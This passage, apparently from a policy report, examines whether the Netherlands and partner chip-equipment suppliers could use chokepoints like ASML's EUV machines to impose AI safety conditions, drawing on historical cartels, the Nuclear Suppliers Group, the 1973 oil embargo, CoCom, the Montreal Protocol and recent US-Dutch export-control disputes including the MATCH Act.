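Outside supply is the bigger threat to Congo's power over cobalt prices. Indonesia, the second-largest producer, gets cobalt from its nickel ore and can produce more as its nickel industry grows. Carmakers can also switch to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt. Most buyers use cobalt to make products rather than burning it every day like oil, so they can draw on stocks for a while. The first year's price rise is therefore weak evidence of how long Congo's power will last.

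Officials could attach conditions to the quotas, because they decide how much each company may export. But those conditions would be of little use for AI safety. As with nickel, chipmakers need so little cobalt that other producers could easily supply them.

### The agreements side by side

| Agreement | Market share | Rule | Who weakened it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (OPEC) | 56% of output in 1973 | Production quotas since the early 1980s | Members over quota; new oilfields elsewhere | Still exists |
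| Tin | 87% of output in 1978 | Price floor, export limits and buffer stock | Brazil and smugglers | Default in October 1985 |
| Coffee | Nearly 95% of trade in the 1980s | Export quotas that importers helped to enforce | Exporters and buyers that had outgrown the quotas; sales to non-members | Quotas ended in 1989 |
| Copper (CIPEC) | 37% of mine output in 1975 | Production cuts, 1974–1976 | Other mines and scrap | Dissolved in 1988 |
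| Bauxite | 85% of non-communist output in 1975 | Taxes that each member set for itself | Australia, Guinea and Brazil | Collapsed after Jamaica left in 1994 |
| Uranium | High, but secret | Joint marketing and withheld sales | New mines and buyers' surplus stocks | Real price back to its old level after about five years |
| Cobalt (Congo alone) | About 70% of mine output in 2023 | Export ban, then quotas | Possibly Indonesia and cobalt-free batteries | Quotas set up to 2027 |

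A high market share was not enough to sustain an agreement. The bauxite group's members held 85% of the market, but those that fully applied the tax held only 32%. Tin producers started with a larger share than OPEC ever had, but lost control after Brazil expanded production. A safety coalition should therefore count only the suppliers that will actually refuse a sale, and consider how quickly others could expand production.

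### What a price cartel can't tell us

These groups all wanted a higher or steadier price, so they are an imperfect guide to how a safety condition would work. A high price rewards every outsider that can produce more, while a safety condition gives outsiders new customers only among the buyers that reject it. Outside supply, which badly damaged the tin and bauxite agreements, should therefore grow more slowly under a safety condition.

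But a high price also pays cartel members for their restraint, and members can see from it that their agreement is working. A safety condition would not pay its members, and its success would be hard to prove, because a sceptical finance minister can always argue that the accident it prevented would not have happened anyway. Coffee importers lost interest in their agreement even though its effect on producers' incomes was easy to measure.

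Small violations could also do more damage to a limit on AI training than they did to OPEC. OPEC's members could sell 10% more oil than agreed and still benefit from the remaining restraint on supply, but a training limit may fail completely if one developer gets enough chips for a single dangerous run.

The gains from a price cartel also outlast it. Uranium producers kept their profits after their cartel lost its power. But if a safety coalition broke up after five years, developers could resume the training it had stopped.

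## When have supplier groups made buyers accept political or safety conditions?

Exporters of nuclear technology have come closest to making buyers accept political or safety conditions. Since 1992 they have generally sold reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if the buyer lets international inspectors check all its nuclear activities, and almost every such country has agreed. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also got reluctant countries to join by restricting trade with those that hadn't. Suppliers were much less successful when they asked for something the other side considered vital, such as the Israeli withdrawal that Arab oil exporters demanded in 1973.

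### Eighteen years to agree on a nuclear rule

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, which used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their exports peacefully. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) explains that the reactor came without safeguards because Canada agreed to supply it before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed. Safeguards are the IAEA's inspections and records of nuclear material, which are meant to reveal whether a country diverts any of it to weapons.

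The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliged its members to require safeguards on nuclear exports. But France, a major exporter, had refused to sign, and other exporters worried that it would undercut them. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, then US secretary of state, brought France into a new suppliers' group. French diplomats feared joining what looked like a cartel of countries that had nuclear technology. Kissinger chose a small, quiet meeting over a public conference and promised that the group would decide by consensus. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

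The group soon agreed on a list of exports that would require safeguards. Buyers also had to promise not to use these exports for explosions and to protect them from theft. They had to give assurances about resale, including the resale of items derived from an imported plant. These resale assurances were a flow-down clause, though they bound governments rather than a chain of companies.

The guidelines covered only what a buyer imported, so a country could open an imported reactor to inspectors and still make plutonium in one it had built itself. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore wanted full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear site in the buyer's country. British officials counted four of the seven members in favour and two more that would follow France. France refused because it objected to linking exports to a treaty it considered discriminatory.

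The full group stopped meeting in 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. By then the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme had made governments more willing to act, and France was preparing to join the NPT. Many members, including the United States since 1978, already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies. In April 1992 the group made these safeguards a condition of all significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for existing contracts and reactor safety. It also agreed to control dual-use goods.

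The NSG adopted the rule 18 years after India's test showed the need for it. A chip coalition that took as long would be ready in 2044, several years after Low and colleagues expect China to be using EUV machines commercially on a large scale.

### What nuclear suppliers prevented

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among sellers helps nuclear weapons spread. A buyer can play sellers off against one another to get a better price and looser inspections, and a suppliers' cartel prevents this. Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014, when South Africa also gave up its weapons. The timing fits the argument, but the NPT and American security guarantees may explain much of the slowdown.

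South Korea's case shows more directly how suppliers used their leverage. In the mid-1970s, South Korea wanted to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials persuaded France to withdraw the offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors South Korea wanted, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade with it. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

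Jang's *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* finds that Canadian rather than American pressure was decisive in getting South Korea to ratify the NPT in 1975. This is an encouraging precedent for the Netherlands, because Canada, also a middle power, used a valuable export to win a safety commitment. But the United States also wanted South Korea to ratify, so Seoul could not turn to Washington for help.

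Pakistan evaded the suppliers' controls. It too lost a French plutonium plant, but by then it was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. The guidelines did not cover the parts it was using, which had ordinary industrial uses. As early as 1976, British officials learned that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, electrical devices also found in lifts. The NSG was no longer meeting, so Britain had to approach other manufacturing countries one by one. Britain was still discussing its own controls in October 1978, and Pakistan had working centrifuges that year.

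Gheorghe calls the NSG of the late Cold War highly effective, while Stewart thinks it became functional only in the 1990s. They disagree partly because Gheorghe's trade data count whole facilities and leave out components, and Pakistan bought components, such as inverters. Suppliers could stop the sale of a large, conspicuous plant much more easily than a shipment of parts. The sale of a new EUV machine would likewise be easier to stop than a shipment of gallium or some spare parts.

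Argentina and Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards in December 1991, four months before the NSG required them. *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales, 1995) lists strong international pressure as one of several causes, along with economic difficulties and the return of civilian government. Their presidents had already visited each other's enrichment plants to build trust. By 1990 both governments had realised that foreign governments wanted real verification. Individual exporters' demands may have helped persuade them, but the NSG's 1992 rule came too late to do so.

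### The exemption for India

Russia was the first to test the 1992 rule. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) reports that Russia claimed its reactor sale to India was exempt because it fell under a 1988 agreement. When the United States asked for evidence of a contract from that time, Russia provided none and went ahead with the sale. In 2001, Russia used the exception for reactor safety to send fuel to India's Tarapur plant, although an "overwhelming majority" of members had expressed strong concerns, according to a US statement quoted by the Arms Control Association.

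China did much the same for Pakistan. People present when China joined the NSG in 2004 told the Carnegie Endowment (2011) that China had ruled out selling Pakistan any power reactors beyond the two already under contract. In 2010 China announced two more, again citing an old agreement. The other members never agreed on a response. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group has no power to punish a member.

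The group approved the largest exception, which was for India. In 2005 the United States and India announced plans for nuclear cooperation, which required a waiver because India still had weapons facilities closed to inspectors. The United States wanted India as a counterweight to China, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. The three countries' governments insisted on an exemption with no criteria for India to meet.

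Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest against the waiver for nuclear trade with India at the NSG's meeting in September 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They gave in after the United States pressed them and India restated its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. India also promised the IAEA wider inspection rights but kept its weapons production outside safeguards. The waiver does not automatically end trade if India tests again. Members can meet to discuss a test, but any one of them could block a cut-off because the group decides by consensus, the rule that had brought France into the group.

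India waited 34 years for its 2008 exemption from the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and during that time it became a more attractive customer and ally. A safety coalition should expect similar pressure to exempt its most valuable buyers. The first exemption would also make it hard to prevent others. China expanded its nuclear trade with Pakistan after 2008, and has since blocked India from joining the NSG.

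The rule has nevertheless held for nearly everyone else. When the group started, only a few countries could supply a complete nuclear programme. The NPT gave suppliers a commitment to ask for, and the IAEA already had inspectors. The superpowers agreed on the aim. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s and come to regret it. The superpowers' understanding to "keep our politics out of the NSG", as one participant described it to Hibbs, survived the Cold War. Most buyers gave up little, because they wanted electricity rather than bombs.

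### The oil embargo of 1973–1974

On 17 October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production by 5% a month. They demanded that Israel leave the territories it had occupied in 1967 and that Palestinians regain their rights. Within days, Arab exporters had also stopped shipments to the United States and begun to cut off the Netherlands, which they considered too friendly to Israel.

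The embargo on the United States and the Netherlands could not leave them short of oil by itself. Arab producers supplied about 41% of the non-communist world's oil, and the other producers' 59% was more than enough to cover the roughly 35% that the two countries used. Oil companies responded by sending more oil from countries such as Iran and Nigeria to the embargoed ports and more Arab oil elsewhere.

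*The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis*, a 2004 history by Duco Hellema, Cees Wiebes and Toby Witte, is subtitled "Business as Usual". The Dutch government banned Sunday driving and briefly rationed petrol, but the country never ran seriously short. It also had some leverage because neighbouring countries relied on Dutch natural gas, which gave them a reason not to abandon the Netherlands.

The production cuts did far more damage and hurt importers everywhere. In *The Prize* (1991), historian Daniel Yergin puts the net loss at 4.4 million barrels a day in December, about 9% of the non-communist world's supply. The official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel to $11.65 by January.

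The Arab states mostly won statements of support. In November 1973 the European Community called on Israel to end the occupation and endorsed Palestinian rights, and Japan soon said much the same. Arab ministers rewarded both by sparing them further oil cuts. The United States became more active in mediating between Israel and the Arab states, and in January 1974 Israel agreed to pull back from the Suez Canal. Israel still held most of the occupied land when the ministers lifted the embargo on the United States in March and on the Netherlands in July.

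European governments gave up little by making a statement, and they had no power to order Israel to withdraw. Similarly, a chip coalition would gain little if TSMC endorsed safe AI, because TSMC trains no frontier models.

### CoCom's four decades

From 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep weapons and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and each member could veto another's request for an exception. For most of its history, it aimed only to preserve the West's technological lead and asked the Soviet Union for no commitment. It is therefore better evidence about keeping suppliers together than about changing a buyer's behaviour.

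Fear of a common adversary helped keep the allies united, but they sometimes disagreed about how much trade to give up. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences, much as the FDPR does today.

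European governments wanted the gas and the factory orders, and they noticed that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the ban. Reagan withdrew the measures in November. Washington had acted outside CoCom and asked its allies to bear costs it avoided.

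CoCom also had trouble catching secret sales. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The sellers obtained export licences by misdescribing the equipment. CoCom learned of the sale only in late 1985, when a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. How much the machines helped is uncertain, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter.

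Near its end, CoCom offered Eastern European countries easier access to Western technology if they adopted export controls that would keep that technology from the Soviet military. Hungary adopted such controls and came off the list of restricted destinations in 1992. By then Hungary wanted to join the West, so the condition fitted its own plans.

### Restricting trade with treaty outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators. Members agreed to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, then to stop exporting them to non-members, and later to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals. A country that stayed out could lose both its supply of the chemicals and foreign customers for its refrigerators.

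Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) found that these measures influenced several governments. South Korea, which exported many products that used CFCs, joined the protocol in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most countries do not recognise it as a state, but it adopted the limits to protect its exports. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The trade restrictions were one reason among several. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to be added if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made compliance cheaper. Barrett considers the threat to restrict trade credible because the restrictions also benefited members by keeping production from moving to non-members.

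The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It immediately banned trade in the most dangerous chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and three years later it extended the ban to a second group of chemicals that have some commercial uses. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The trade bans therefore worked partly by giving a powerful domestic industry a reason to support the convention.

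They did not persuade governments to join if those governments had strong security reasons to stay out. The convention now has 193 members, but Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed without ratifying. Syria joined in 2013 only after the United States threatened air strikes.

Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the convention's ban on trade with non-members applies to Taiwan even if it follows the convention's rules. The Montreal Protocol lets members trade with a non-member if they find that it is complying. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, or its members might have to stop trading with Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

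### How often economic pressure works

The best-known estimate comes from the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, which covers 204 episodes. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the target met the demand, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more.

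| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| All | 204 | 34% |

An earlier edition had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, but the political scientist Robert Pape rejected most of them in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He argued that military force had decided 18, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge. That left five, or about 4% of all cases. Elliott replied that Pape set too high a standard, because governments usually combine sanctions with other pressure.

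Pape's standard is more relevant to a chip coalition, since the Netherlands and Japan would not back a safety condition with force. But both counts probably understate how often economic pressure works, because a target that gives in to a threat may never face sanctions and so may not appear in the data. The counts also include few cases involving a product with only one supplier.

The size of the demand may matter more than the overall average. Outside testing would be a modest policy change for most developers, but a strict training limit would be a major one, especially for a government that regards AI as essential to its security.

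### Export-control groups in 2026

The NSG now has 48 members and is one of four groups that coordinate controls on sensitive exports. The others are the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group for missiles, and a group for chemical and biological materials. All four work by consensus. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta write in a 2026 backgrounder for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that Russia has been using its membership of three of them to veto additions to their control lists.

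American support has also weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced contact with foreign governments. The Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. China has introduced its own controls on minerals. Bromley and Maletta warn that using controls this way damages the trust these groups need.

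The groups still have some value. Wassenaar members have discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers within the group, then adopted them nationally when it could not agree. Smaller coalitions can move faster, but they also have problems. *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (Rogowsky, 2026) describes the 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment as informal, with unpublished terms. It finds that coordination among the G7 countries lags well behind their national controls and proposes a standing alliance with common lists and shared licensing data.

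A safety coalition would need at least that much organisation. It could not operate through Wassenaar, because Russia could block it there. SIPRI distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all destinations for security reasons, from sanctions, which try to change one target's behaviour. A safety condition would fall between the two. If it applied to every buyer on the same terms, members could more easily defend it as an export control.

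### Does AI have what the successes had?

| Case | Main demand | Other sources of supply | Great powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Inspection of all nuclear sites | Few | Both superpowers in favour | Most buyers accepted; India won an exemption |
| Arab oil embargo | Israeli withdrawal | Many | United States was a target | Statements and a partial pullback |
| CoCom | Usually none | Some neutral countries and secret sellers | Soviet Union was the target | Western controls lasted over 40 years |
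| Montreal Protocol | Limits on ozone-damaging chemicals | Shrinking as countries joined | Both in favour | Universal membership |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons, and inspections | Few for the most dangerous chemicals | Both in favour | 193 members; a few holdouts |

Suppliers in the AI supply chain have one advantage over nuclear suppliers, which is that they have fewer competitors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Gheorghe points out that a buyer cannot play sellers off against one another when there is only one, which almost never happened in the nuclear market. EUV machines normally have only one seller.

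The great powers are a much harder problem. In Gheorghe's theory, only they can discipline suppliers, and they cooperate badly when their rivalry is intense or there are more than two of them. A lithography coalition has fewer suppliers to discipline, so it could start without a great power. But Canada had US support when it pressured South Korea, while the Netherlands might face opposition from both Washington and Beijing, because a training limit would bind the developers both governments rely on.

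AI also lacks an equivalent of the NPT and the IAEA. Belfield proposes building both, starting with national rules for frontier developers and the existing network of government AI safety institutes. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. He expects this to take years or decades. Until then, a supplier would have to write the standard and find the inspectors itself, and buyers could dismiss both as biased.

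The biggest difference may be in what buyers want. A country that wanted nuclear power could accept safeguards and still get all the electricity it had planned for. A frontier developer wants to train larger models, which a training limit would forbid. Independent testing before release is closer to nuclear safeguards, because a developer could accept it and still sell a model that passed.

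## Could the Netherlands and its partners withstand retaliation?

The Netherlands alone probably couldn't withstand American retaliation for long enough to make a safety condition work. If new EUV machines were withheld, the supply of chips wouldn't fall noticeably for a year or more, while the United States could start to hurt the Dutch within days. Support from the rest of the EU would help. But other European governments are defending ASML's right to sell machines, and they may be much less willing to defend a decision to withhold them.

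### How Washington got its way, 2022–2024

The best evidence on the balance of power comes from two years of negotiations over ASML's sales of immersion DUV machines to China. ASML already could not sell EUV machines there, because the Dutch government had withdrawn its licence in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

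In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment that Chinese fabs could use for advanced chips. It then asked its allies to do the same. American toolmakers lost sales, Lam Research most of all. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible, called this a "down payment" meant to win allies over. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in November that Washington couldn't simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too".

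President Joe Biden brought up the machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither government published. In June the Netherlands introduced its licence requirement for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a circuit with the layer below, so a lower figure means greater precision. The requirement covered ASML's three most precise DUV models.

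A licence requirement stops a sale only if officials refuse the licence, and at first Dutch officials didn't. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who blamed the Dutch government, according to one American official. The Dutch government had not expected so many sales, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink too. In January 2024 the government revoked licences for two of the DUV models.

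In October 2023 the United States also extended its export rules to more foreign-made chipmaking machines. The rules normally don't cover a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. The Commerce Department cut the permitted share to zero for immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres that were going to advanced fabs. ASML then needed an American licence to send those fabs two older models that Dutch law let it ship freely.

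In September 2024 the Dutch government put those models on its own control list, and the American rule stopped applying to them. The Dutch regained the right to decide on these exports by adopting the restrictions Washington wanted. That December the United States used its foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

### What the negotiators remembered

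Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch any leverage in these talks. Dylan chose ASML because it is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could hope to own. If it gave the Dutch little leverage, weaker chokepoints would probably give their owners even less.

American companies accepted restrictions before ASML did, and ASML sold a great many machines in the months before the Dutch followed. Dylan argues that little of this apparent success was due to Dutch pressure. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking, the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the extra sales ended soon after American officials noticed them. The interviews also suggested that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure.

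Dylan also asked why Washington hadn't used the FDPR sooner. One official said using it would have been very easy, and another called it a "pistol on the table". Most said the Biden administration held off because it wanted to rebuild its alliances. Another concern was that allies would design out American parts. No former American official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait, and several wished they had pushed harder.

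This evidence is useful, but there isn't much of it. Dylan studied one negotiation, spent a few weeks on the research, and doesn't give the number of interviews. Former officials may also be reluctant to admit that a small ally deterred them.

The dispute differed from a safety condition in two ways. First, it was about China, which the Dutch government was coming to distrust, so the government had little reason to start a fight with the United States, its main protector. Second, Washington was making the demands, whereas under a safety condition the Dutch would be asking the United States to restrain one of its most valuable industries. American officials did not fear Dutch retaliation in 2023, but no Dutch minister had threatened to stop deliveries to TSMC.

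Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage over a leading power only if:

- the leading power can't easily replace the input
- losing the input would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power
- the middle power can endure escalation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as it needs to

ASML's EUV machines clearly meet the replaceability test. Whether the Dutch could meet the other two tests depends on how the United States could retaliate and what it would lose by doing so.

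### Why the United States has so many ways to respond

The political economist Susan Strange distinguished between the power to force someone to do a particular thing and the power to shape the framework in which everyone has to act, which she called structural power. In *States and Markets* (1988) she found structural power in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge. The Netherlands controls one very important point in production, while the United States is strong in all four areas.

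*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can use such a position against others. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper tests the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the Belgian-based system banks use to send one another payment instructions.

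SWIFT's response to American sanctions on Iran is a discouraging precedent for the Dutch. When the United States reimposed the sanctions in 2018, the EU opposed them and forbade European companies to comply, but SWIFT still disconnected several Iranian banks that November. SWIFT is a European company under European law, but the banks that use it need access to dollars. ASML could be in a similar position if Dutch and American orders conflicted.

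The Netherlands can also monitor buyers and cut them off, though to a lesser extent than the United States. ASML told American officials that it can account for every EUV machine through remote telemetry, and the Dutch government can cut buyers off by denying export licences. But the Netherlands has nothing like the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), so most of its authority over a machine ends once it is exported.

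The FDPR gives Washington a great deal of influence over ASML because so much of an EUV machine is American. ASML builds the light source in San Diego and would need years to replace it. It also has its largest research centre outside Europe in Connecticut and makes some of its inspection tools in San Jose. The machines also contain chips designed with American software. ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, according to Dylan, though this probably matters less now that the early patents have expired.

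However, these powers are much better for stopping a sale than forcing one. In 2023 Washington wanted ASML to ship fewer machines, and a ban was enough. If the Dutch refused to sell machines to TSMC over a safety condition, Washington would want ASML to ship more. It could threaten to withhold the light sources, but carrying out that threat would leave TSMC unable to get machines from anyone.

Boekestijn and Forethought want middle powers to threaten to supply China if Washington refuses to bargain. The Netherlands can refuse to sell EUV machines, but it can't credibly threaten to supply them to China, because ASML couldn't build them without the same American parts, including a light source from San Diego.

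The US would therefore probably retaliate outside the chip industry. CSIS reports that allies already worry that the US could impose tariffs or cut off weapons and intelligence if they don't follow its export controls.

| American response | What the Netherlands would lose | What it would cost the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding light sources and other parts | New EUV machines, and in time repairs | The same machines, which its own AI companies need |
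| Tariffs | Sales to American customers | Higher prices, and possibly EU tariffs in return |
| Ending access to AI models and cloud services | Tools that companies and public services use daily | Customers, and the trust of other allies |
| Financial sanctions | Payments in dollars | Disruption at banks that do business with both countries |
| Withholding weapons, spare parts or intelligence | Much of its defence | A weaker NATO |

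Dutch military dependence on the United States is an especially difficult problem. The Dutch air force flies American F-35s, which rely on American parts and software updates much as a fab relies on ASML. A Dutch cabinet that thought Russia might attack within a few years would find it very hard to risk American protection over a danger from AI that many of its voters doubt.

A change of president might make retaliation less likely, but the United States would still have the means to retaliate. Legal Theory Blog's *Heath on the Chokepoint State* (2026) summarises law professor J. Benton Heath's argument that the second Trump administration has made control of financial and data networks central to how it governs. Heath adds that administrations of both parties have used these techniques.

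### What a halt would cost American AI companies

Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that Europe has the stronger bargaining position. One reason to think so is that American AI companies depend heavily on growth. They are building data centres for chips that fabs have not yet made, and almost every one of those chips will come from a fab that uses ASML's machines, for which no substitute will be available in the meantime at any price.

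The physical shortage would develop slowly. If ASML's deliveries stopped completely, fabs would after six months have about 10% fewer EUV machines than expected under its delivery plans, and 19% fewer after a year. Fabs could absorb most of that shortfall by making fewer phone chips.

Investors would react much sooner, because they value AI companies on the profits they expect years ahead. If they believed the Dutch would hold out, share prices could fall within days and developers would find it harder to borrow for new data centres. An American president might care about that long before any developer ran short of chips. The Netherlands would bear some of the losses, though, since its large pension funds own many American shares. ASML's share price would also drop.

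The Dutch economy could probably bear the direct cost for a while. ASML's €32.7 billion of sales in 2025 equalled a little under 3% of Dutch GDP, and a safety dispute over EUV would not stop all of those sales. The government could borrow to compensate ASML and its suppliers, which received €16 billion from the company in 2024. Compensating the whole country for tariffs or the loss of cloud services would be much harder.

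Casteels disagrees with Ryan about which country depends more on the other. Casteels argues that the Netherlands has few substitutes for American markets and components, whereas Washington can use the FDPR if the Dutch don't cooperate. This argument is persuasive when Washington wants to keep machines away from China, because an American ban can replace a Dutch one. It is much less persuasive when the Dutch withhold machines that Americans want, because the US can't obtain EUV machines by issuing a rule.

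Casteels also notes that less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe. The company therefore couldn't rely on home customers to replace lost sales, but few European fabs would suffer directly from a refusal. European carmakers and phone buyers would still be hurt by a shortage of chips from Taiwan.

China is a bigger problem for Ryan's side. Chinese companies have no EUV machines to lose, so a halt would slow American AI but not Chinese AI. Washington would probably see this as a threat to its security and accept large losses to end the halt. Because the Americans would be more determined, a halt might fail even if it cost the United States more money than it cost the Netherlands.

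ASML could have an effect sooner by ending service for machines already in use. That would put far more pressure on Washington, but also on Taiwan, South Korea and everyone who buys electronics. The Dutch would then need to withstand the anger of many governments at once.

### The MATCH Act

The current dispute over ASML shows what the Dutch government does when Washington threatens the company. As introduced in April 2026, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act; U.S. Congress, 2026) would give allied suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. American officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

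If an ally still hadn't complied, Washington would apply its own controls to that country's exports. Those controls could cover any equipment that contains American parts, or even a chip probably made with American technology. The bill also lets officials restrict what American components may be used in, so they could stop a light source in San Diego without inspecting a factory in the Netherlands.

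The bill covers every immersion DUV machine regardless of its overlay, so the thresholds the two governments negotiated in 2023 and 2024 would no longer matter. Washington could lift its controls once an ally had adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. The Dutch would keep formal control only as long as they used it as Congress wished. The law would expire after five years.

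For several months the bill looked unlikely to pass. According to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, this changed in November, when new reports about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore weakened the influence of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued for looser controls. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

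The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). On 30 November it raised the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers, which the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He insisted that European controls worked, with "no leakage".

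Prime Minister Rob Jetten then called the plan "extremely unwise" while beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, and Jetten announced his own direct appeal. By 8 December a Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, had said that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to argue against it (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)).

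None of these reports describes the Dutch government threatening to withhold a machine. The bill could cost ASML sales to a country that provides about a fifth of its revenue, and the government has responded with letters, visits and help from its neighbours. This may simply be sensible, since lobbying takes little effort and could still work. But if the cabinet won't mention its strongest threat to protect ASML's income, it seems unlikely to use that threat for AI safety.

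### Would the rest of Europe stand by the Dutch?

The November meeting is encouraging for a coalition because it shows that large EU countries will publicly side with the Netherlands against Washington. Germany's support matters most because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply parts that ASML can't replace. Zeiss has also warned that the American measures would burden European companies.

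However, those governments were supporting more trade. German suppliers gain when ASML sells machines and would lose orders if it withheld them. Washington could also cite Šefčovič's principle that controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed, to oppose a Dutch safety condition on machines for Intel or TSMC.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to respond with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change a member's policy. A qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion has occurred, so no single government can block that finding. But the Commission may take four months to investigate, and the Council needs another eight to ten weeks to decide. The Netherlands would have to hold out alone for much of that time. American diplomats would also argue that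 the Dutch had used coercion first.

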